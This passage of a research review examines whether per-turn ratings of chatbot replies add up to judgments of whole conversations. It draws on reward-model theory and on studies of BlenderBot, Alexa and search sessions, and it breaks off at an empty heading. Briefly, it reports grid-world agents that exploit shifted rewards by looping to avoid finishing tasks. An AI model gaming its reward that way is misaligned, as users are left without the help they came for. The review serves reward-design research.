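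Adding 4 to every rating gives an ordinary scale from 1 to 7, and B now has the higher sum, even though the judgment of each reply is unchanged. Adding a constant $c$ to every rating adds $cT$ to the sum of a conversation with $T$ turns, so the longer conversation gains more. In this example, adding 1 produces a tie, and adding more puts B ahead. A developer who adds up ratings from 1 to 7 is treating a slightly bad turn as better than no turn, perhaps without noticing.

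The total of thumbs ratings also depends on the number assigned to a thumbs-down. The potter gave three thumbs-up and two thumbs-down. If a thumbs-down counts as 0, her total is 3, and further bad turns don't lower it. If it counts as −1, her total is 1, and one more bad turn lowers it to 0.

Under the first axiom, a turn should get zero if the conversation would have been exactly as good without it. Kahneman and colleagues think that feelings have a natural zero point, as temperature does. Someone who puts each hand in a different pail of warm water will eventually report that both hands feel neither hot nor cold, even though one pail is warmer. On their account, the neutral feeling is constant even though the stimulus that produces it varies.

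Such a zero point is harder to find for replies. The middle of a rating scale often means "acceptable", and a user may find a reply acceptable but still wish she hadn't spent three minutes on it. Expectations also change. Mitrouchev imagines a woman who becomes rich enough to afford caviar and then enjoys tuna less. Similarly, someone used to a very good assistant may mark down a reply that would have delighted her two years earlier. Asking "Was this turn worth having?" would at least target the right zero point.

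Comparing mean ratings avoids the difficulty, since adding 4 to every rating raises every mean by 4 and leaves their order unchanged. But the mean ignores length, so a conversation of ten equally bad turns gets the same score as a conversation of just one.

### Rewards learned from comparisons have no fixed zero

A reward model trained on choices between replies is in a worse position than a rating scale. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so a constant $c(x)$ added to every reply to history $x$ cancels, and no number of choices can reveal it. It doesn't cancel when someone adds up rewards along a conversation:

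$$\sum_t \big[r(x_t,y_t)+c(x_t)\big]=\sum_t r(x_t,y_t)+\sum_t c(x_t).$$

Two conversations that start with the same message soon have different histories, so their rewards include different constants. Suppose one has rewards of 1.0 and 0.5 and the other 0.2 and 0.8, for totals of 1.5 and 1.0. Adding 2 to the reward of every possible reply at the second turn of the second conversation raises its total to 3.0, which is now the higher of the two, although the model still predicts the same human choices. Equal length protected against the zero problem with a rating scale, but it doesn't help here.

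A trained reward model outputs definite numbers, but these include a constant for each conversation history that is set by the model's design and training, not by the human choices. The constant is harmless when a developer trains on one reply at a time. For instance, the method of Baldo and colleagues removes it by subtracting the average rating of sixteen replies to the same history.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best policy when tasks vary in length. In one example, an agent on a grid loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. If the reward for every step rises by 2, the agent gains a point each time it moves, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons between stretches of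 equal length fit both versions of the reward equally well. In the paper's experiments, the usual method performed catastrophically on such tasks until the researchers corrected for this. A conversation that ends when the user has what she needs is also a task of variable length.

One remedy is to include comparisons that involve stopping. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) did this for 30 small grid worlds, using training data that included stretches continuing past the end of the task, where every further step is worth zero by definition. This made a large difference when the learned scores served as rewards, although an arbitrary bias towards or away from ending often remained. For dialogue, the equivalent would be to ask raters whether they would rather have had the next turn or have stopped there. Choices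 between whole conversations of different lengths would also give some information about where zero lies, because a constant added to every turn does not cancel when the lengths differ.

### Scores that already look ahead

Adding up scores also requires knowing what each one covers. Knox and colleagues doubt the usual assumption that people choosing between two stretches of behaviour prefer the one with the larger sum of rewards. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it. In the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

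Their alternative is that people judge by regret, the distance between the choice made and the best one available. Let $V^*(x)$ be the expected return from history $x$ if every later reply is the best possible, and let $Q^*(x,y)$ be the expected return if the assistant first gives reply $y$ and then continues in the best way. The regret of the reply is

$$\text{regret}(x,y)=V^*(x)-Q^*(x,y),$$

which is zero for the best reply and positive for any worse one.

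To test this, Knox and colleagues taught online workers the rules of a delivery game on a grid, with points for coins and for reaching the destination and a heavy penalty for hitting a sheep. The workers then chose between pairs of short routes. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did, and reward functions learned on the regret assumption led to better driving. But these workers knew the rules and could see the map, whereas the potter couldn't recognise a good choice about the kiln. Knox and colleagues note that judging by regret assumes people can recognise a good choice, which is less likely where they have little expertise.

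Consider what this means for the first turn of the tax conversation, with invented rewards.

| First reply | Reward in turn 1 | Best reward then available in turn 2 | Return | Regret of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about sales | −1 | +3 | 2 | 0 |
| Guess the sales | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

A rater who considers only the reward in turn 1 prefers the guess, but a rater who judges by regret prefers the question. If the assistant does the best it can in turn 2, that turn has no regret, so the total regret is 0 for the conversation with the question and 2 for the one with the guess. The two returns also differ by 2. Differences in total regret and return always match in this way when the user's responses are predictable, because the intermediate values cancel and the regrets over a complete conversation add up to $V^*(x_1)-G$, the best possible return from the opening message minus the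 actual return. Adding up regrets therefore ranks complete conversations with the same opening correctly. If users' responses are partly random, the sum measures the quality of the assistant's decisions instead of the result, so a sensible question that happens to offend this user adds no regret.

Adding up the ratings gives the wrong result if raters instead score each reply by the value of its own turn plus everything that follows from it. The question gets 2 and the reply after it gets 3, for a total of 5. The guess gets 0 and the reply after it gets −1, for a total of −1. The totals differ by 6 instead of 2 because the sum counts the benefit of turn 2 twice.

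If people do judge by regret, ordinary training on their choices learns the negative of regret rather than a reward. Knox and colleagues call this quantity the optimal advantage in the 2024 paper, and they use it to explain why training on one reply at a time works so well for chat models. Choosing the reply with the highest score is the right policy if the raters have already taken the future into account. Adding up these scores is riskier, because the best reply to every history must score exactly zero, and comparisons don't ensure this. In grid worlds, an agent that could raise its total score by going in a circle avoided finishing the task.

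The explanation depends on raters having this foresight, which Zhang and colleagues doubt. The grid-world result doesn't settle whether raters have it in conversations, where nobody can see all the possible paths ahead.

Instructions can also affect the answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained groups of ten people to judge routes by either summed reward or regret, and each group's choices moved towards the rule it had learned. When people learned a rule in one game and applied it in another, only the training in summed reward carried over. The researchers suspect that working out regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring. Changing only the question on the screen also shifted choices in some settings. Developers have seldom had to choose between the two rules so far, because the difference mostly disappears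 with single replies and, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, comparisons over several turns are not yet widely used in training.

### Moments or memory?

If someone solved all these technical problems and summed a user's feelings perfectly, but the user looked back and disagreed with the result, should the sum or the user's later judgment count?

Kahneman and colleagues argue for judging experience moment by moment with a story about a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One of them gives him a painful electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten, so he has no preference between them, but the shocks are still bad for him. Similarly, a user who spends forty minutes with a confused assistant before getting a brilliant answer has still lost that time, whatever she remembers. People also agree that duration matters once someone draws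 their attention to it, so many of them wouldn't then defend a verdict that ignores it.

On the other side, memories outlast experiences. Mitrouchev quotes a 2005 paper by Kahneman and the economist Robert Sugden, which suggests that people may see life as a stock of memories, more like a photograph album than a home movie. Kahneman later moved further in this direction, saying in a 2018 interview that people want to be satisfied with their lives and that most of them weren't interested in the happiness he had spent years measuring. *Happiness fast and slow* (2024) describes this as a move towards a storytelling view of what matters to people. Mitrouchev takes it as a reason to consider building the theory on remembered utility. A longer and more painful procedure would then be better if patients remember it as less bad.

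Some of this dispute is about when to stop counting. Remembering is itself an experience, so a sum that runs for long enough already includes good memories. One of the extended outcomes in the 1997 paper is a safari in Kenya together with the slide shows and storytelling that follow. The potter will rarely think about her tax form again, so the minutes she spent on it make up most of the experience, but a conversation about a bereavement may come back to someone for years. As Mitrouchev concedes, though, a sum that includes all later recollection is hardly practical to measure.

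A better argument for the retrospective verdict is that the user knows more by then. Kahneman used to tell of a man who had been enjoying a recording of a symphony until a terrible screech at the very end, and who complained that it had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman replied that it had ruined only the memory, which seems right for music. But a user might enjoy a conversation until the assistant admits in its last turn that it has been using the wrong year's tax rules. If she then gives the conversation one star, she is correct, because the earlier turns were worthless to her all along. A developer who treated her rating as peak-end bias and replaced it with the average of her turn ratings would discard the best evidence in the dataset. The star rating alone doesn't show whether the ending spoiled her memory of a good conversation or revealed that the earlier turns were bad.

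Someone who thinks memory should count may still hesitate to make an experience worse to improve the memory of it. Armitage examines this for doctors who prolong a painful procedure so that it ends more gently. The practice adds a few minutes, but patients who remember the procedure more favourably may come back for the next one, which can catch disease early and save resources for others. But patients would probably consider extra pain with no immediate medical benefit significant, so they can't give informed consent unless the doctor tells them about it. Nobody knows whether the gentler ending would still improve their memory if they were told, since the patients in the colonoscopy trial didn't know which version they had received.

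Armitage also rejects two common excuses. The practice is more than a nudge, because patients who don't know about the extra minutes can't refuse them. The pain also can't be excused as a side effect, which medical ethics sometimes permits, because the doctor uses the prolonged discomfort to improve the memory.

The trial's uncertain return rates already weaken the argument that patients benefit, and that argument is even weaker when applied to a chat. A patient who returns for a colonoscopy may avoid cancer, but when an assistant adds a pleasant, useless turn to the end of a conversation, the higher rating most clearly benefits the company that runs the assistant.

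## Do ratings of whole conversations follow the ratings of their turns?

Researchers need conversations rated both turn by turn and as a whole to find out how people's judgments of the turns shape their overall judgment. Few have collected such conversations, and most who did used systems much weaker than today's assistants.

The most thorough comparison, *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), used chatbots that are now outdated. It tested BlenderBot, a family of Facebook chatbots that made small talk. The largest version had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is tiny by current standards.

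### Six replies and a final score

In each chat, a crowdworker played a character described in two sentences. The worker's first message was always "Hi!", and the chat ended once the worker and the bot had each sent six messages. In one version of the test, the worker marked whether each of the bot's replies was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end scored the bot from 1 to 5 on much the same qualities.

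Smith and colleagues then predicted the final score from the six turns:

$$\text{final score} = b_0 + b_1 m_1 + b_2 m_2 + \dots + b_6 m_6,$$

where $m_t$ is the average of the three marks for turn $t$. If the workers had simply averaged the turns, the weights $b_1$ to $b_6$ would be about equal. Instead, the weights generally rose towards the end of the chat, so a good reply in a late turn went with a larger gain in the final score than a good reply in an early one. This is a recency effect.

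The evidence for a recency bias is thin. There were about 68 final scores for each of the four bots, and Smith and colleagues say only that workers may have such a bias. Even a sensible worker who remembered every turn would give the first ones less weight, because they were mostly greetings and pleasantries, which reveal little about a bot. The same worker also rated the turns and the whole conversation on one screen, which, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, may have made the two sets of ratings agree more than they otherwise would.

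Even so, the final scores were not just the turn marks on another scale. For human-likeness, both put the four bots in the same order. For interestingness they did not:

| Bot | Replies marked interesting | Final score for interestingness |
|---|---|---|
| Large BlenderBot | 44% | 4.22 |
| Small BlenderBot | 39% | 3.83 |
| Large bot with no dialogue training | 39% | 3.30 |
| Large BlenderBot, short replies allowed | 35% | 3.76 |

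The bot with no dialogue training had learned only from Reddit posts. Workers who judged replies one at a time found its replies as interesting as the small BlenderBot's, but its final score was half a point lower. It led the BlenderBot in the last row by four points on interesting replies, yet its final score was almost half a point lower. With roughly 400 marks for each bot, that lead could easily be chance, but the gap in final scores is harder to explain that way.

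The reasons workers gave in another part of the study suggest an explanation. Workers who preferred a reply from the Reddit bot tended to mention a topic, such as robots or Paris, while those who preferred the large BlenderBot used words like "follows", "responds" and "acknowledges". A remark about robots can be interesting by itself even if its connection to the conversation is unclear.

### The method can change the winner

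Smith and colleagues compared the bots by five methods. In one, the worker saw two replies at every turn, one from each bot, and the chat continued from the reply the worker chose. In another, workers read two finished chats and chose the better bot. A third did the same with chats in which each bot talked to itself. The last two used the turn marks and final scores described above. The researchers converted these into win rates by repeatedly drawing ratings for two bots and counting how often each scored higher.

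The table gives the large BlenderBot's win rate on the question of which bot seemed more human.

| Method | Against the bot with no dialogue training | Against the small BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a reply at each turn | 93% | 54% |
| Choose between chats with people | 54% | 61% |
| Choose between chats of a bot with itself | 61% | 55% |
| Mark each reply of one bot | 62% | 52% |
| Score one bot at the end | 73% | 66% |

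Dialogue training looks decisive when workers choose a reply at each turn and barely detectable when they choose between whole chats. Part of the difference is arithmetic. The 93% comes from a winner-takes-all rule, under which a bot that wins most of the turns gets credit for the entire chat. If a bot wins $x$ turns and its rival wins $y$, Smith and colleagues also calculate

$$\text{linear} = \frac{x}{x+y}, \qquad \text{squared} = \frac{x^2}{x^2+y^2}.$$

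An assistant that wins three turns out of five scores 60% under the linear rule, 69% under the squared rule and 100% under winner-takes-all. For the comparison in the table, the linear rule gives 81% over all six turns and 84% when the first turn, a greeting, is left out. With the greeting left out, the squared rule gives 88% and winner-takes-all gives 93%. Dropping the greeting and switching from the linear rule to winner-takes-all therefore account for 12 of the 39 points between 93% and 54%.

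The other 27 points have several possible sources. Smith and colleagues suspect that a nonsensical reply is obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation but easier to miss for someone reading it later. The chats also differed. When a worker picks the better reply at every turn, the weaker bot continues from a history of replies the worker preferred, whereas a bot left alone has to continue from its own mistakes. So the gap shows that the method matters a great deal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of judging a whole conversation instead of adding up judgments of its turns.

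The comparison with the small BlenderBot shows the opposite pattern, with the large bot winning 54% by turn and 61% by chat. But a typical turn-by-turn comparison used about 40 chats, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance. The first-turn result is more informative. The large bot won only 29% of first turns, apparently because it said "Hi" or "Hello" less often than the small one. Adding up turn ratings penalizes the bot for this as heavily as for a bad answer in turn 5.

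In the last two rows of the table, the same workers judged the same chats, and the final scores separated the bots better than the turn marks did. A five-point score can record finer differences than a set of yes-or-no marks, so their advantage may have little to do with judging the whole conversation. Detecting a difference between bots took slightly fewer hours of work with the average of the two kinds of rating than with the final scores alone, so the turn marks contained some information that the final scores did not.

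### What an average of turns leaves out

Two studies of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa tested how well turn ratings predict a user's final rating. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019), ten users carried out tasks such as finding a film and then playing its soundtrack, and gave 1,042 ratings of whole conversations. The researchers had trained a model to predict how expert annotators would rate each turn. They combined the average of these predicted ratings with other information about the conversation, such as its length and how confidently Alexa had recognized the speech.

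The average turn rating was the most important single predictor. Including it raised the share of conversations that the best model correctly classed as satisfactory or unsatisfactory from 68% to 79%, but raised the correlation with the exact rating only from .58 to .60. It seems useful for detecting that something went wrong and much less useful for telling a 4 from a 5, though with so few users both improvements are uncertain.

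The same paper also tested running ratings, where annotators rated the interaction so far at every turn. In principle, the changes in a running rating are turn scores that do add up to the final one. But these annotators' ratings had a correlation of only .20 with each other and .32 with the users' own turn ratings. When other annotators judged each reply separately, their ratings correlated .94 with each other, and their average correlated .76 with the users' ratings. The annotators giving running ratings also disagreed about where one task ended and the next began. Alexa users often jump between unrelated requests, so a running rating might work better for a conversation with one clear purpose.

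Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, looked for qualities that belong to the whole conversation. Five crowdworkers read each of 40 dialogues in which one person recommended films to another. They first rated three selected replies for relevance and interestingness. They then moved to a new page, without being able to go back, where they judged the whole conversation on four qualities and gave it an overall rating from 1 to 5.

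| What workers judged | Correlation with overall rating |
|---|---|
| Relevance of a reply | .56 |
| Interestingness of a reply | .36 |
| Understanding what the film seeker wanted | .79 |
| Completing the task | .83 |
| Arousing interest in an unfamiliar film | .83 |
| Efficiency | .57 |

The two turn-level qualities together explained 58% of the variation in the overall rating, and the four conversation-level qualities explained 83%. All six explained 84%, so the workers' turn ratings added almost nothing to what their conversation-level ratings explained.

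The gap probably makes turn ratings look weaker than they are. The workers rated only three replies per dialogue, and may not have rated a reply that was decisive. They also rated four qualities of the whole conversation on the same page as the overall rating, so a generally good or bad impression would have raised or lowered all five ratings together.

Two other results don't depend on these correlations. Relevant replies almost always came from satisfactory dialogues (96%), but so did 43% of the irrelevant ones, so one bad reply often didn't spoil a dialogue. The workers also called just over half of the dialogues inefficient, meaning that no suitable film came up within three exchanges, yet 64% of those dialogues still counted as satisfactory. In their comments, the workers forgave the extra turns if the film seeker got a good suggestion in the end. A few comments were complaints about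 repetition, including one about a recommender who made good suggestions over and over, even though each of those suggestions could deserve a high turn-level rating.

### Does the last turn count most?

Siro and colleagues report that success in the final turn affected the overall rating more than earlier success. Among the additional reasons they found in the workers' comments, the most common, at about 11%, was a good result at the end.

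Researchers studying web search had already reported something similar. A search session is a series of queries with a common aim, so each query and its results roughly correspond to a turn. *Towards Designing Better Session Search Evaluation Metrics* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory study in which people worked on complex search tasks and rated the pages they opened, each query and the whole session. Satisfaction with the session was most closely related to the latest queries. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2019) also found the strongest correlation with the last query. It also found that satisfaction with one query depended on the other queries in the session, so the ratings a developer might want to add up were not independent.

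These findings contradicted the usual way to score a session. *Cascade or Recency* (2020) explains that standard measures gave later queries less weight, on the theory that users pay them less attention. Suppose one user rates three queries 5, 3 and 1, and another rates them 1, 3 and 5. Both sessions average 3, but with illustrative weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the first scores 3.7 and the second 2.3. Putting the largest weight on the last query instead would swap the two scores. *Cascade or Recency* proposes measures that combine fading attention with a recency effect, and tests them by their correlation with users' satisfaction. How much each effect mattered varied dramatically with the difficulty and complexity of the task, so using the same weights for every session would be wrong.

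The last query may matter so much because a search usually stops when the person has found the answer or given up, which makes that query the best available evidence of whether the search worked. The same applies to the film dialogues and to the potter, whose totals finally agreed in turn 5. Memory may also play a part, since the cold-water and colonoscopy experiments suggest that people remember endings especially well.

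The BlenderBot chats had no task to complete and stopped after six turns regardless of how they were going, so success at the end can't explain their recency effect. The uninformative greetings at the start might still explain it, at least for the first turn or two. To separate the effect of memory from the effect of results, researchers would need conversations in which the user gets what she came for well before the end.

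### Longer conversations and bad starts

*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) is the largest of these studies to use a recent assistant. It covers about 2,100 conversations from a crowdsourcing service, with an average of 8.7 turns. Participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale at the end of each conversation, but the study has no ratings of individual turns.

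Gooding and Grefenstette used the distances in meaning between messages, timing, and the number of turns to predict which of two conversations a user had rated higher. To measure distance, they converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. One signal is the distance between the first request and the first reply. Another, volatility, is the average distance between consecutive messages. A model with only these signals was right 68% of the time, against 70% for a language model that read the text. Combining the two raised this to 80%.

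Satisfaction fell by about 0.08 points with each additional turn, so a ten-turn conversation scored about 0.4 points lower than a five-turn one. The drop was steepest when people were looking for information (0.12 per turn) or solving a technical problem (0.11). For creative tasks such as brainstorming, length had no significant linear effect. The sample of creative conversations was fairly small, at 176, but it was larger than the sample of 142 information-seeking conversations, where the effect did appear.

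Longer conversations scored lower, whereas they would have scored higher if users added up mildly positive turns. This doesn't refute duration neglect, because the classic experiments tested whether length matters beyond how the moments felt, and Gooding and Grefenstette had no record of how each turn felt. Conversations often run long because the assistant keeps failing. The potter's third and fourth attempts to reconcile her totals would lower her rating because they failed, even if the number of turns itself had no effect.

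Li, Park and colleagues (2021), in *DEUS*, build the cost of length into a model of digital assistants. A user starts with a patience budget $b$ that depends on the difficulty of the task, and every turn uses some of it up:

$$\text{satisfaction} = b - (c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_T), \qquad c_t > 0.$$

The user leaves when the task is done or the budget runs out, and a failed conversation scores zero. If the budget is 6 and the user finishes after three turns that cost 1, 1 and 2, satisfaction is the remaining 2. This is still a sum of turn scores, but every turn lowers the total, and the user is rewarded only for finishing the task. The model suits a request to book a taxi but fits brainstorming poorly, since the turns are then part of what the user wants. Li and colleagues assume that the costs of turns add up, so their model is not evidence for that claim.

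Gooding and Grefenstette also found that satisfaction was lowest when the first reply was close in meaning to the request but the conversation then became erratic, a pattern they call the "Broken Promise" effect. Satisfaction was highest when the first reply was far in meaning from the request but the conversation was then very stable. They conclude that users reward an assistant for recovering from an early error.

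That conclusion needs more support. No participant said that the first reply was an error. Distance in meaning is a poor substitute for such a judgment, because conversations in the same data tended to get higher ratings when their replies were farther from the user's stated goal. A useful question such as "Did you keep receipts?" may be far in meaning from the request that prompted it. Gooding and Grefenstette also chose to discuss the combinations with the largest differences in predicted satisfaction. For the strongest combination, the difference was 12 points, although the rating scale had only five levels. This suggests that the most extreme predictions describe conversations that hardly ever occurred.

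Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, cite Gooding and Grefenstette's paper for the claim that early turns disproportionately shape how good an interaction seems. Gooding and Grefenstette's data can't show this, because they include only one rating per conversation and none per turn. Their finding about recovery, if it holds, even suggests that a good continuation can make up for a poor start.

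Gong and colleagues don't actually give early turns more weight in their main results. Their benchmark uses a language model to play the user and another to score each reply. In a conversation of $T$ turns, the first two each get weight $\alpha$, and the others share the rest equally:

$$w_1 = w_2 = \alpha, \qquad w_t = \frac{1-2\alpha}{T-2} \quad \text{for } t \ge 3.$$

In the main results, $\alpha$ is 0.10 and $T$ is at most 10. Every turn in a ten-turn conversation gets a weight of 0.10, which is a plain average. In a five-turn conversation, the first two turns get 0.10 each and the last three get about 0.27 each, so the early turns count for less. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.15 favours the early turns in a ten-turn conversation, but it didn't change the ranking of the 17 models.

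Gong and colleagues also report a "warm-up effect", in which 16 of the 17 models scored lower for empathy in the first two turns than later. The benchmark can't show whether those early replies have more influence than later ones on a user's overall judgment, because its users are simulated. The BlenderBot and search studies are old and limited, but their researchers had ratings of both the parts and the whole, and they found that the later parts had more weight in the overall rating.

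### Is there a peak effect?

We found no direct test of the peak-end rule on chatbot conversations. Such a test needs a graded rating of every turn, a rating of the whole conversation, and enough conversations whose best or worst turn differs clearly from the average. The BlenderBot regression, the film dialogues and the correlations with the last query are evidence only for recency, because none of them compares the influence of the end with that of a peak.

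Reanalysing the BlenderBot marks would probably not help. Workers judged about 70% of the large bot's replies human-like. If the marks were independent, 99.9% of six-turn chats would contain at least one human-like reply and 88% would contain at least one that wasn't, so almost every chat would have the same peak. A yes-or-no mark also doesn't show whether a reply was slightly off or ruined the conversation.

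The clearest peak effect comes from search, but for single queries rather than whole sessions. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that satisfaction with a query depended mainly on the most useful page the person opened. A later study by Liu, Mao and colleagues is less decisive because it found that average and maximum usefulness were both good predictors. It makes sense that one excellent page can be enough for a query, because the user can ignore the others. In a chat, the pages are more like several suggestions within one reply than separate turns, so these findings are little evidence on whether one excellent turn can make up for weak ones.

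Gooding and Grefenstette's data also contain hints of peaks. Satisfaction was lower when the reply farthest from the user's message was very far away, which looks like a bad peak. But it was also lower when the average distance was large, and the analysis doesn't separate the two effects. In casual chats, satisfaction was related to how close the closest reply was to what the user had said. Gooding and Grefenstette interpret this as a sign that "peak moments" of connection matter, but nobody asked the users whether they had experienced any.

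The other Alexa study, *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, 2020), tested a related idea, that users don't weigh every success and failure equally. The researchers collected 3,129 conversations in which experts rated the turns and users rated the whole conversation. They then trained a neural network that learns how much weight to give each turn. Its predictions had a correlation of .70 with the users' ratings, compared with .63 for an earlier model that used the average turn rating. The new network also had more information about the text, so the improvement can't be attributed to the learned weights alone, and the margins of error overlap.

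The paper reports the weights for one unsatisfactory conversation of twelve turns, in which a user tries to find out where the film *Hustlers* is showing. The network gave slightly more weight to the failed turns, as expected from a negative peak effect. The learned weights range from 0.073 to 0.090, while equal weights would be 0.083 each. The average of the network's own predicted turn ratings is 2.54 out of 5 with the learned weights and 2.65 with equal weights. In this example at least, the learned rule is very close to the plain average. In the meta-analysis by Alaybek and colleagues, the plain average was also about as good a predictor as the peak-end score.

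## Does it matter whether the user or an outside reader judges?

In the second Alexa study, experts rated the turns and users rated the whole conversation. When ratings like these disagree, the reason may be that a good conversation needs more than good turns, or that experts and users want different things. The grid below separates these two explanations.

| Who judges | One turn | Whole conversation |
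|---|---|---|
| The user who took part | User's turn rating | Retrospective rating |
| Someone who only read it | Reader's turn rating | Transcript verdict |

Comparing a reader's turn ratings with the user's retrospective rating changes both who judges and what they judge. A comparison within a column changes only the first, and a comparison within a row changes only the second.

### Did the users forget?

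Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues studied 687 spoken conversations between real users and a chatbot (*User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, 2021). The users rated each conversation at the end. Later, an annotator read the conversation, marked every reply as acceptable or not, and rated the whole from 1 to 5. The average of an annotator's marks correlated reasonably well with the annotators' overall ratings, but not with the users' ratings. The team also annotated 87 conversations with paid testers, but had no ratings from the testers to compare.

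The team published the correlations a year later in *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022). They also used software to estimate how positive each user message sounded, based on the words and the voice.

| Average over the conversation | Correlation with reader's rating | Correlation with user's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reader's marks for the replies | .50 | .16 |
| Sentiment of the user's messages | .48 | .38 |

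The 2021 paper's explanation is that a user who has been talking aloud may forget the early part of the chat, while an annotator can reread it. If forgetting were the only cause, users' ratings should match any average over all the turns poorly, because the average would include turns the user had forgotten. Yet the average sentiment of the users' messages predicted their ratings more than twice as well as the readers' marks did, so the ratings evidently reflected something about the conversation that the marks did not capture. Forgetting may still have weakened both correlations, and a user who was annoyed throughout would have a low sentiment average and could give a low rating even if she remembered only the end.

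The .50 also needs no explanation from memory. One annotator supplied both the marks and the rating, so any personal taste would have affected both. Ghazarian and colleagues add in the later paper that readers of a transcript can't hear the user's tone of voice. (The observers who estimated colonoscopy patients' pain were at least in the room.)

### When users can reread

A better test of the memory explanation would let the users reread the dialogue too. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022) came close, using 1,131 text dialogues in Chinese. Fifty-one users brought their own questions, such as which book to read, and 25 other people acted as the search assistant and looked up the answers. After each dialogue, the user reread it, rated each turn from 0 to 4, and then rated the whole dialogue.

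Nine outside readers, in groups of three, followed almost the same procedure. They read the dialogue, rated its turns in order and then rated it as a whole, while trying to take the user's point of view.

Chu and colleagues then paired dialogues by the same user, one the user had rated satisfactory (3 or 4) and one the user had rated lower (0 to 2). The task was to pick the satisfactory one, so guessing would be right half the time.

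| Basis for the choice | Correct |
|---|---|
| Average of the user's own turn ratings | 86% |
| Average of the readers' turn ratings | 65% |
| Readers' verdicts on the whole dialogue | 65% |
| The same verdicts after the readers had discussed them | 69% |

Whether the readers judged turns or whole dialogues made no difference. Results were 21 points worse with the readers' turn ratings than with the user's. Nobody had to rely on memory in this comparison, so users' forgetfulness can't explain the gap.

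The 86% is probably too high, though, because the users rated the whole dialogue right after rating every turn. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged users to base one rating on the other. If a user gave a star rating without reviewing each turn, it might match her turn ratings less closely, so the true gap between users and readers could be smaller than 21 points.

In the first Alexa study, outside annotators' ratings of single replies matched the users' own fairly closely. Those users had mostly made specific requests, and a reader can usually see whether Alexa carried them out. A reader would find it harder to tell whether a book recommendation was what the user had hoped for.

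### Readers who agree can still be wrong about the user

Developers often check annotators by measuring how well they agree with each other. The usual measure is kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is how often the annotators agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If two readers agree on 45% of dialogues when chance would produce 50%, kappa is −0.10.

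In Chu and colleagues' study, kappa for agreement among the three readers was initially about −0.13 for both turns and whole dialogues. This understates how close their grades were, because this version of kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as just as large a disagreement as a 0 against a 4. In more than 85% of cases, all three gave the same grade or one differed by a single grade. When the researchers reduced the scale to satisfied and unsatisfied, kappa rose to 0.17 for dialogues and 0.28 for turns.

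The readers then revised their ratings in stages. For whole dialogues on the full scale, kappa rose to .18 after they learned that they disagreed and looked again, to .40 after they saw each other's ratings, and to .96 after a discussion.

The discussion hardly changed how well the readers' ratings matched the users'. In the test above, the match rose by four points. Another test used the full scale to compare pairs of dialogues that a user had rated differently, and the readers put them in the user's order 71% of the time both before and after the discussion. The readers had mainly learned to agree with one another. A developer can't infer what users thought from a high kappa between annotators, although it is often taken as a sign of good labels.

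Agreement before discussion is more informative. When all three readers independently gave a dialogue the same grade, the user had given that grade 62% of the time. When only two readers agreed, the user's grade matched theirs in 48% of cases and the third reader's in 37%. A majority vote discards the third reader's grade, although it often matched the user's.

Chu and colleagues also examined 33 dialogues where the user's and the readers' ratings differed by at least two grades. The user gave the lower rating in 29 of them. The most common complaint was that replies were too short to be useful (eight dialogues), while in three they were too long. Two users disliked waiting for slow replies, and one found the tone aggressive. Eight gave no reason. The readers didn't experience the waits, but they could see the short replies and minded them less, perhaps because they didn't need the answers.

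### What leaving adds

Users also reveal something by continuing or stopping, but stopping is ambiguous. The potter leaves when her form is finished, and someone else leaves because the assistant is hopeless. Chu and colleagues model these as two separate reasons:

$$P(\text{continue after turn } t) = p_t(1-s_t).$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the user still has patience, and $s_t$ is the probability that she already has enough information. If $p_t$ is .9 and $s_t$ is .3, she continues with probability .63. Both $p_t$ and $s_t$ depend on the earlier turns, including their ratings and the length of the replies. The researchers fitted the model to the points where users had left, then used it to estimate satisfaction with the whole dialogue.

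Modelling departures raised the share of correct choices from 65% to 70% with the readers' turn ratings, slightly more than the readers achieved by discussing whole dialogues. This takes little extra work, since the log already records the user's departure. But a simpler formula, which weighted turns by position and made two adjustments based on length, also reached nearly 70%. Modelling departures added almost nothing with the users' own turn ratings.

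The best position weights gave more weight to early turns, contrary to the recency effects in the BlenderBot and search studies. Ghazarian and colleagues found that later turns mattered more in their spoken chats. Satisfied users stayed for 3.15 assistant turns on average and dissatisfied users for 2.62, the opposite of the pattern in Gooding and Grefenstette's data. A weighting rule learned from one kind of conversation may therefore be wrong for another.

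### Language models as readers

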